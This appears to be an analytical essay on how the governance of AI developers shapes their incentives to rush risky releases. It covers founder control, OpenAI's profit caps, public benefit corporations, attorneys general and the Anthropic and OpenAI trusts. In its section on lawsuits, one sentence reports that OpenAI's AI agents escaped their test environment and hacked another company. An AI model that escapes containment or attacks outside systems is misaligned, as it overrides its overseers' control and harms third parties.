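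Meta's virtual-reality division shows how long a founder can resist pressure from investors. Its losses alarmed them in 2022, when Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds. Zuckerberg dismissed 11,000 staff across the company but kept the division, which still accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. A founder with the same determination could delay a dangerous model for years or release one against everybody's advice.

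### What happens at founder-led companies

*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) tested whether concentrated power leads to extreme results. A chief executive counted as powerful if, for example, he or she had founded the company or was the only insider on its board. Share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, as one would expect if nobody moderates the leader's decisions, good or bad.

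Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that large American companies run by their founders spent more on research, plant and equipment than other large companies did. Investing in the founder-run companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3 percentage points a year, or by 4.4 points after adjusting for other traits of the companies and their leaders.

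Studies of two-class shares are less favourable when they separate votes from ownership. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of them and less when insiders held more of the votes. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that as the gap between votes and ownership widened, chief executives received higher pay and made acquisitions that were worse for shareholders. By this measure, Zuckerberg's position is more worrying than Musk's, because Zuckerberg's share of the votes is 4.5 times his ownership share, compared with about twice for Musk.

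Dual-class structures look better among newly listed technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on listings since 1980. Technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns. The structure has also become common. It was used by 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025, and Anthropic's founders have since adopted a version of it.

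None of these studies measured harm to the public. The closest evidence is the research on product recalls, in which stock options seemed to have almost no effect on founders. However, *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident than Professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) found that founder CEOs of large American companies spoke more optimistically than professional CEOs and more often forecast earnings that proved too high. In the release example, owners should wait once the chance of failure exceeds about 23%, so a founder who estimates a 30% risk at 15% will rush the release and believe that the decision is prudent.

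### What to expect from each company

Alphabet can be expected to accept delays readily and protect its existing products from embarrassing or costly failures, but to hurry when AI threatens its search business. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together can outvote all other shareholders. Brin, at least, favours speed. In early 2025 he urged staff working on Google's Gemini models to work about 60 hours a week. Two things would count against this prediction: Alphabet holding back a finished model for many months while rivals were visibly taking its search users, or taking large risks while search was secure.

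Microsoft is likely to respond most to its share price and business customers, so it will probably be more careful about security breaches and unreliable products than about harms its customers never notice. Evidence against this prediction would include delaying a release for safety for a long time, with a lower share price and no commercial benefit, or repeatedly releasing products that drove business customers away.

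Meta's pace in AI will probably follow Zuckerberg's convictions more than investors' wishes, with large bets and sudden changes of direction. His appetite for risk is probably fairly high. A costly delay that he chose for public safety, without a court or regulator forcing it, would be evidence against this. If Meta abandoned an AI strategy he still believed in because outside shareholders objected, his control would matter less than his voting power suggests.

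SpaceX will probably take the most risk of the four because it has less spare cash than the others, its founder faces the fewest checks, and its shareholders can rarely sue. This prediction would look wrong if xAI regularly postponed competitive models for expensive safety work, particularly when SpaceX needed money and an early release would have raised its share price.

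## Profit caps

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI was a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns to a set multiple of their investment. Any excess went to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

### How the 2019 cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and soon wanted far more computing power than donations could pay for. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. OpenAI also capped employees' returns. It negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected the multiples to fall in later rounds, when investors would be taking less risk.

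OpenAI described the cap mainly as a way to share a windfall. It expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. It also foresaw a conflict over the money, so only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts.

### What is known about the later caps

OpenAI did not publish the later multiples. Most of the details came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers that gives Microsoft's terms.

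| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Cap | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | About 7 times | $92 billion |

The total matches the one in a Microsoft board memo from January 2023, and according to GeekWire, Microsoft's Satya Nadella confirmed the $92 billion figure in court in May 2026. The lower multiples fit Sam Altman's 2021 remark, quoted in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap was "single digits now". According to the filing, Microsoft also asked OpenAI to leave the 20-times figure out of its public announcement. Microsoft's finance chief wrote in an internal email that the cap was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

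From 2025, Microsoft's profit cap was to rise by 20% a year, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid Microsoft the full amount. Ignoring inflation, four increases would have raised the cap from $92 billion to $191 billion, and ten would have raised it to $570 billion.

*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, said OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion under the 2023 agreement before the nonprofit received any of the excess. (The figure in the lawyers' filing is $261 billion.) The $275 billion included the nonprofit's own capped claim of $6.08 billion, or 2.2%.

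The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its famous 100-times cap came to slightly more than $10 billion, about 4% of the $275 billion. Nearly all the money OpenAI might have owed came under other caps, which the public knew little about.

### When a cap changes the decision

In the release example, waiting is worth 100 and rushing has an 80% chance of yielding 130. Suppose investors own the company but can receive no more than K, and a nonprofit takes anything above that. For any K between 100 and 130, the investors' average payoffs are:

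waiting = 100

rushing = 0.8 × K

Rushing pays only when 0.8K is more than 100, so K must exceed 125. A cap below 125 makes investors prefer to wait. A cap between 125 and 130 reduces their gain, but they still rush. A cap above 130 has no effect.

A cap of K = 110 does even better. If the chance of failure is q, investors rush when (1 − q) × K exceeds 100. With this cap, they rush when q is below one in eleven, or about 9%. Rushing makes sense below exactly the same threshold when everyone's gains and losses count, so investors who cared only about money would make the choice that is best for everybody.

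A cap of 110 is right only if a failure does harm of 200. If the harm were 1,000, the cap would have to be about 102.7, and nobody can estimate the harm from a real model that closely. Raising the cap each year would also lead investors to rush again, since a single 20% increase takes it from 110 to 132.

Competition weakens the cap further. If rivals would cut the waiting developer's value to 80, investors rush whenever 0.8K exceeds 80. A cap of 110 no longer stops them, because rushing gives them 88. The cap would have to be below 100, which is less than the company would have been worth without the rivals.

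### When the 100-times cap would have bound

A cap affects decisions like this one only when the company's value is already close to the level at which investors reach the cap. For OpenAI's first investors, that took at least five years. Fortune (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Without dilution from later funding rounds, he would have reached his $5 billion cap when OpenAI was worth $100 billion. If those rounds had halved his share, OpenAI would have had to be worth $200 billion.

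The table compares this with OpenAI's valuations. Mathews (2024) gives the valuation for early 2024, and OraCore's *OpenAI’s private valuation hits $908.81B* gives those for 2023, October 2024 and March 2025. The last valuation follows from the value of the foundation's stake.

| Date | Valuation | Multiple, no dilution | Multiple, share halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $28 billion | 28 | 14 |
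| Early 2024 | About $80 billion | 80 | 40 |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | 157 | 79 |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | 300 | 150 |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 500 | 250 |

The first investors therefore probably reached their profit cap, on paper, between mid-2024 and early 2025. OraCore puts the 2019 valuation at $1.94 billion, which would move the date towards the end of that range.

The combined cap on all investors took about as long to matter. In October 2024 the $275 billion limit was 1.75 times OpenAI's valuation, above the 1.25 at which investors in the example become cautious. The ratio would have fallen to 1.25 at a valuation of $220 billion, which OpenAI passed within five months. But the real limit was higher, because each new investor added a claim and the cap's yearly increases were about to begin. For most of the time it was in place, the cap gave investors almost no reason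 to prefer delay.

Microsoft's known behaviour fits this. According to the filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's board halved a planned first investment of $2 billion, hoping that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize", and later wanted to see $100 million of revenue before committing another $10 billion. These are an opponent's claims in a lawsuit, but an investor so far below its cap would probably want growth as much as any shareholder does. The cap on Microsoft's investment returns also did not limit its profits from its own products that used OpenAI's models, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

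### The temptation moves to the nonprofit

The money above a cap has to go to somebody. With K at 110, the release example looks like this:

| | Delay | Rush, goes well (0.8) | Rush, goes badly (0.2) | Rush, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 100 | 110 | 0 | 88 |
| Nonprofit | 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Outsiders | 0 | 0 | −200 | −40 |

With the cap, the investors lose 12 on average by rushing. The nonprofit gains 16 on average, four times what the owners gained without a cap, because it receives nothing if the developer waits and 20 if a rushed release succeeds. In OpenAI's case, the nonprofit also controlled the company.

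The cap makes the investors something like lenders, who can't gain much from a great success and so worry about failure. The nonprofit resembles the shareholders in Jensen and Meckling's indebted firm, who gain from volatility.

The cap also affects spending on safety. The uncapped owners turned down extra testing that costs 25 and halves a rushed release's chance of disaster to 0.1. If the capped company pays for this testing, a successful release is worth 105 instead of 130. The capped investors' average payoff rises from 88 to 0.9 × 105 = 94.5, so they want the testing. The nonprofit's average payoff falls from 16 to zero because nothing is left above the cap, so it would refuse the testing if it considered only money.

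The charity would wait if it counted a dollar of harm to strangers as heavily as 40 cents of its own money, and a charity that exists to benefit humanity should count it as a full dollar. Its directors can't keep the money, though running a much richer foundation would bring them influence. But they may think very highly of their own grants. If they believed that each dollar they gave away did $3 of good, they would value the 16 at 48, more than the expected harm of 40, and could rush believing they were doing the right thing.

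### Losses stay where they were

A profit cap limits investors' gains but not their losses. Because of limited liability, investors with a cap of 128 get an average of 102.4 from rushing, and they choose to rush whether a failure causes harm of 200 or 20,000.

A profit cap can make owners wait, as a large enough cash reserve can, but it doesn't provide money for victims if the developer rushes anyway. The developer still has no assets after a failed release, and the nonprofit has money for victims only if earlier successes have already taken the company past its cap.

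### The exchange of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI said it wanted to replace the capped structure with ordinary shares (OpenAI, 2024). It completed the change on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose it (Fortune, 2025). Musk asked a court to undo the for-profit structure but lost in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

| Holder | Share of OpenAI | Approximate value |
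|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Staff, former staff and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Microsoft's stake was already worth more than its old limit, which would have been about $110 billion after one 20% increase. GeekWire adds that the new agreement removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, but it also cites a report that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion.

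The foundation gave up its right to everything above the caps. Whether it got a fair price depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns and how much it would have owed others under the caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics including a former OpenAI employee, points out that OpenAI has never disclosed the caps' details. Suppose OpenAI owed everyone but the foundation $500 billion, which allows for money it raised after 2023.

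| Total that OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | 26% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On this assumption, the foundation does better with ordinary shares if OpenAI pays out less than about $680 billion, and much worse if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable. The 20% increases would have raised that break-even point each year.

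The warrant makes up some of the difference. It entitles the foundation to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and to more of them the further the price exceeds that target. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter article, cites a report that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI were valued at $5 trillion. Even then, the foundation would have far less than the $4.5 trillion in the table.

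The exchange did, however, reduce the foundation's incentive to rush. In the release example, a nonprofit with 26% of the ordinary shares has 26 if the developer waits and an average of 0.26 × 104 = 27.04 if it rushes. It therefore gains 1.04 on average from rushing, compared with 16 under a cap of 110. The other shareholders would have lost by rushing under that cap, but now gain 2.96 on average.

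The warrant instead strengthens the incentive to rush. If it gave the nonprofit another 5% of the company whenever the company's value passed 120, the average gain from rushing would rise to 0.8 × 0.31 × 130 − 26 = 6.24. Not For Private Gain objects to the real warrant for this reason, warning that it could bias the foundation's decisions about releasing models. The warrant's long term weakens the effect, since one hurried release in 2026 may have little influence on the share price in 2040. The foundation's directors may still come to see fast growth as part of their duty to the charity.

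### How much money developers need

OpenAI's main reason for dropping the cap was the cost of computing. In 2019 it expected to have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By March 2026 it had raised $178 billion, according to OraCore. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that making its services widely available would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions.

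This also applies to Anthropic, whose filing lists $417 billion of future leases, more than five times the record sum it raised when it went public. A mutual thrift would cover its obligations from retained profits, but an AI developer can't cover leases this large that way.

Whether a cap keeps investors away depends on how likely they are to reach it. Suppose an early investor sees a 5% chance of getting back 60 times the investment and otherwise expects to lose it all. The average return is 3 times the investment. A 100-times cap doesn't change that, but a 6-times cap reduces the average to 0.3, so the investor refuses. A later investor who sees an even chance of getting back 4 times the investment or nothing expects an average return of 2 times, which a 6-times cap doesn't affect. OpenAI's plan to lower the multiples as it grew was therefore sensible.

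But a 6-times cap would not make the later investor cautious either. In the release example, a cap restrains investors only if it is below 1.25 times what the company is worth when it waits. If OpenAI had offered the later investor a cap of 1.25 times the investment, the average return would have been 0.63 times the investment, and no one would have invested. A cap high enough to attract investors can restrain them only years later, once the company's value has grown close to the cap. By then, a developer that still needs money is looking for new investors, whose returns are still far below their caps.

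### The dispute over removing the cap

OpenAI argued in 2024 that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It had some evidence for this. *The Mask Comes Off* (Mowshowitz, 2024) notes that recent investors could demand their money back with interest if OpenAI did not finish its transition within two years. Obsolete estimates that OpenAI might have had to repay $26.6 billion. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, approved its last $22.5 billion around the time of the restructuring, and The Fletcher School reports that it finalised a $41 billion investment two months later.

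The economist Luigi Zingales disagreed, arguing in remarks quoted by Obsolete that a cap of 100 times the capital invested "does not really constrain" fundraising. He suspected that the real purpose was to escape the charitable mission. He was right about the 100-times cap, but Microsoft's later investments were capped at 6 times, and the caps for other recent investors are not public. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. That complaint is about who controls the company, and the foundation kept control after the cap was removed.

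This does not prove that OpenAI could not have raised the money with caps in place. Investors who expect a company to agree to remove its caps have reason to make their money conditional on it, even if they would have invested anyway. But OpenAI's rivals make the claim more believable, because an investor who could buy uncapped shares in Anthropic would want something in return for accepting a cap at OpenAI, such as a lower price.

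Another reason Altman gave in his letter was that the capped structure made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* interprets this as a claim that competition will prevent any single developer from earning the enormous profits people once imagined, so the nonprofit gives up less by losing its right to them. If so, investors also gain less from removing the caps. Obsolete's later article concludes that investors must now see a real chance of reaching the caps, because OpenAI is fighting to remove limits that matter only if it does extremely well.

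OpenAI's valuation supports that conclusion. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the caps totaled about $272 billion. In October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion. If that was the price of their capped claims, they expected to collect at least 58% of the maximum on average, before allowing for any return on their money. Either they thought OpenAI would very probably reach its caps, which would make the nonprofit's right to the excess very valuable, or they already expected the caps to disappear.

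The case for keeping the caps is therefore much stronger as a way to share wealth than as a safety measure. Under the caps, most of OpenAI's profits were meant to go to the public if they became enormous. But the caps did little to discourage OpenAI from rushing, and could have given the nonprofit a reason to want it to rush. They were also hardest to keep once they began to cost investors money, because OpenAI needed those investors to pay for its next computers.

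## Public benefit corporations and the duty to weigh the public interest

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (PBC) when it gave up its profit cap, and Anthropic has been one since its founding in 2021. The PBC form changes what directors may consider when they decide whether to take a risk, but unlike a cap, it doesn't limit investors' earnings.

### Delaware's rules

Delaware law governs both companies and has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is still a for-profit corporation, and ordinary corporate law applies to it except where the PBC rules differ.

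A PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, must name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people or interests other than the shareholders. The software company Veeva Systems, one of the few publicly traded PBCs, converted in 2021, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Veeva's stated benefit is to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs, which many ordinary companies could also claim to do.

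Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its public benefit with the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects, but the law doesn't rank or weight the three. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test very few decisions would fail.

Owning shares does not alone give a director of a public benefit corporation a conflict of interest in weighing profit against the public interest, unless it would create a conflict at an ordinary corporation. Dario Amodei sits on Anthropic's board and held about $20 billion of its shares at the listing price. The size of his stake alone would not disqualify him from voting on how to weigh profit against safety.

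Directors also face little personal financial risk. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. If a PBC's directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate of incorporation says it does. A shareholder who proved such a failure might get a court order against the decision but would rarely get money from the directors.

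At least every two years, the company must give shareholders a report on its public benefit. The report must include the objectives the board set, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts about that progress, and an assessment of whether the company met the objectives. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it, though it can bind itself to do either.

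Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Suits on behalf of an ordinary corporation have no such minimum, according to a legal textbook published by H2O.

| Company | Minimum that applies | Smallest holding that can sue |
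|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, listed | $2 million | About 24,100 shares at the $83 listing price |
| OpenAI, not listed | 2% | About $17 billion at the May 2026 valuation |

Before Anthropic listed, its shareholders also needed a 2% stake to sue, which at $83 a share would have been worth about $28 billion. Now $2 million of shares is enough, so the directors' duty is much easier to enforce. Most of the investors who can now sue presumably want higher profits, but a charity could buy $2 million of shares and sue because the board had neglected safety. To sue on the company's behalf, it would have to own the shares before the decision it objected to. People harmed by a bad release cannot use these rules, because the directors owe them no duty under the statute.

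### How Anthropic and OpenAI word their missions

Anthropic's October 2026 filing commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The blogger Simon Willison (2026) compared older versions of the company's certificate of incorporation. The 2021 version gave the company's aim as humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

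OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles, describes the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The mission in the company's legal documents also refers to AGI's safe development and distribution, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The difference in wording could matter if a board ever considered stopping AI development. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop AI responsibly, so a board that stopped would have some trouble showing that it was promoting that benefit. OpenAI's mission is a result that another company could bring about. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first and to start helping it. The critics at Not For Private Gain welcomed OpenAI's agreement to keep the charter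 but pointed out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company.

Neither text specifies how much risk directors should accept. A director who expects AI to cure diseases could cite either text to argue that each month of delay means more deaths, while one who fears an accident could cite the same words to argue for waiting. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" may not even ask the right questions about what counts as a public benefit.

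### What a board may do in the release example

In the release example, rushing gains the owners 4 on average and costs outsiders 40. Suppose a board counts each dollar of harm to outsiders as w dollars of shareholders' money:

value of rushing compared with waiting = 4 − 40w

The board should wait if w is above 0.1. If rivals would cut the developer's value to 80 while it waits, the owners gain 24 by rushing, and the board should wait only if w is above 0.6. Delaware's rules allow either value of w, so competition can change the decision of a board that sincerely cares about the public.

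The board has even more freedom because it also estimates the danger. If it puts the chance of failure at 5% instead of 20%, rushing is worth 0.95 × 130 = 123.5 to the owners, with an expected loss of 10 for outsiders. The net value of 113.5 is higher than the 100 from waiting, so even a board that counts outsiders' losses in full would rush. A court would be unlikely to overrule an informed estimate just because it was optimistic.

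An ordinary corporation's directors can usually delay a release too, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions. A board that gives up 4 can say that a reputation for care will earn the money back. That claim is harder to believe when the cost is 24 and customers would never notice the harm. In a 2010 case about Craigslist, a Delaware court held that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot openly pursue a policy that aims not to maximise its value for shareholders. A PBC's directors can openly accept the loss of 24 to spare outsiders an expected loss of 40, and shareholders who sued would probably lose.

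Shareholders can still punish the board outside court by selling their shares, which lowers the share price and makes raising money more expensive. They can also vote against directors, although special shares at both OpenAI and Anthropic limit the effect of those votes.

The public benefit corporation form does not change anyone's payoff. Investors and founders still gain on average by rushing, so the form helps only if the people in charge already want to wait. A low enough profit cap, by contrast, would have made investors prefer to wait.

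### When someone offers to buy the company

Public benefit corporation status changes a board's legal position most clearly when someone offers to buy the company. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for about $44 billion. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, they would have breached their duties by refusing such a high price.

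That is slightly too strict. Delaware courts have let boards reject bids they consider too low, and the duty to get the best price generally begins once a board has decided to sell control. But Twitter's directors would have struggled to defend a refusal if their own advisers thought the company was worth much less than the offer.

Suppose two bidders want the developer in the release example. One plans to rush and offers 103 in cash, and the other plans to finish the safety work and offers 99. An ordinary board that had decided to sell would normally have to take the 103. A PBC's board could take the 99. That would cost shareholders 4 and spare outsiders an expected loss of 40. The PBC's board could also lawfully take the 103 if it had weighed the public's interests and found the extra money more important.

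A buyer might not keep PBC status for long. Delaware once required a two-thirds shareholder vote to abandon it but dropped that rule in 2020. A majority is now enough unless the company's governing documents require more. Musk's xAI gave up the status after about a year.

### What researchers have found about PBCs

Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, found that conventional venture capital funds were willing to make early investments in public benefit corporations. At a much larger scale, Anthropic raised $26 billion in a private sale of shares on top of its record listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

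OpenAI, by contrast, said that its investors wanted ordinary equity, and it removed their profit caps. Investors seem much happier with a duty to weigh the public interest than with a limit on their returns. They may believe careful companies earn more in the end, but they may also expect the duty to cost them very little.

In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Haskell Murray (2015) checked companies with a similar legal form in other states and found that fewer than one in ten had produced the reports the law required. Most of these companies were small, and a large listed company would find it harder to ignore the rule. Delaware's courts have rarely had to interpret the balancing duty, so lawyers are still largely guessing how a judge would apply it.

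The thrift studies measured how much risk mutuals take, but none of this research did the same for PBCs. A good test would be hard to design because listed PBCs are few and, as Ortutay notes, much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them, the eyewear seller Warby Parker, has little capacity to cause a catastrophe. Companies also choose whether to become PBCs, and the same kind of self-selection weakened the thrift studies.

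### The attorneys general

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Delaware's rules impose, because two state attorneys general had power over the nonprofit that controlled the company. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so neither attorney general had a similar chance to set conditions for it.

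In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to become an ordinary PBC that its nonprofit would no longer control. As *Not For Private Gain* points out, only shareholders could then have sued if the company grossly disregarded its mission. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed for changes, and OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main terms.

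The most important term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. In the release example, they must therefore ignore the owners' gain from rushing, whether it is 4 or 24. The directors should wait unless an early release would benefit humanity by more than the expected harm of 40. They could still convince themselves that it would, for example because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

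OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission every year, and its executives must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the mission or in who controls the company. This requirement doesn't give the state a veto, so an attorney general who objected might have to go to court. A San Francisco court hears disputes about the agreement.

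Some evidence suggests that the arrangement has slowed releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified during Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested model delays and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays were or what they cost. OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the strict rule covers. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where profit and mission may also conflict.

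The agreement relies on officials with interests of their own. It commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California and credits the company with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. An attorney general who forced a long delay might put some of those benefits at risk. However, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI's user safety, data practices and child protection in June 2026, days after the company had filed confidentially to go public.

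### Lawsuits by Musk and by nonprofits

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, accused it of betraying its original charitable purpose. A jury rejected his $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026) on May 18 (Fortune, 2026). If a co-founder with Musk's money could not win, an ordinary member of the public would have even less chance of enforcing the mission. Musk also runs a competing developer, which makes him an odd person to enforce it.

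Still, the case forced OpenAI's leaders to answer questions under oath. Much of what the public knows about Microsoft's profit caps, Altman's outside investments and the safety committee's delays came from the case. Such exposure may discourage some bad decisions even when a lawsuit fails.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's law against unfair business practices. It begins with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company.

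This approach avoids the limits of PBC law, since the nonprofits don't need to own shares or show that a board struck the wrong balance. They do have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which could be difficult when the worst harm lies in the future. The suit treats PBCs and ordinary corporations alike, so if it succeeded, it would restrain Meta as much as Anthropic, and neither would gain an advantage by hurrying.

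Developers can also be sued for going too slowly. In September 2026, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). PBC status protects directors from their own shareholders when they choose to wait, but it does not protect the company from customers who accuse it of agreeing with rivals to delay. This could matter a great deal, because each developer loses much less by waiting if the others wait too.

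### A signal or a protection?

Sceptics see PBC status mainly as a signal to staff, customers and politicians. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different structures, they all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". A signal is most convincing when it would be hard for an insincere company to send, but PBC status is easy to adopt and, as xAI showed, easy to drop. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic, in its filing, plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, which investors would want to know about if they took the mission seriously.

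Defenders can answer that a legal protection may matter even if directors rarely need it. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto had no legal force. A statute protects a PBC's board that turns down a rich bidder or gives up a year's profit, and the board's lawyers can tell it so before it decides. Leaders who want to wait may therefore do so more often, even if no case ever reaches a court.

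The sceptics are probably right that the form makes little difference to ordinary release decisions, since any board could justify a short delay and the form gives nobody a new reason to want one. The protection should matter when waiting is very expensive, the benefit goes almost entirely to outsiders, and the leaders favour waiting anyway. In that situation, Anthropic's board is free to wait, while OpenAI's has something closer to an obligation. If both developers behave just like Google when safety becomes expensive, that would support Lévesque. If one of them openly accepts a large loss for the public's sake and defeats a shareholder suit over it, that would show the form gives a board protection that a mission statement could not.

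## Control by foundations and trusts

A public benefit corporation's board may lawfully give up profit to protect outsiders, but whether it does depends partly on who can appoint and remove its directors. Shareholders hold that power at an ordinary company, but at OpenAI and Anthropic most of it belongs to a mission guardian, which is a foundation or trust that has power over a company's board but no duty to maximise investors' returns.

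### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the company that builds OpenAI's models and can veto its major transactions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block any company action related to safety and security, as Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and investors cannot dismiss them.

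If Sam Altman wanted to release a model that the committee thought unsafe, the committee could stop the release. If he ignored the committee, the foundation could replace the company's directors, who could then dismiss him.

In practice, the foundation's directors would mostly be replacing themselves. Fried and Reiter note that all but one of them also sit on the company's board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Altman sat on both boards. The overlap lets the foundation's directors hear whatever the company's board hears. But directors who have just approved a launch for the company are unlikely to overturn it on behalf of the foundation. The separation Fama and Jensen recommend between the people who make decisions and the people who check them therefore depends heavily on Kolter's committee.

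### Anthropic's trust and share classes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share with no right to profits. It has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and appoint new trustees by majority vote, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a "purpose trust", which exists to serve Anthropic's mission, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people.

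Anthropic's October 2026 filing divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
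| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

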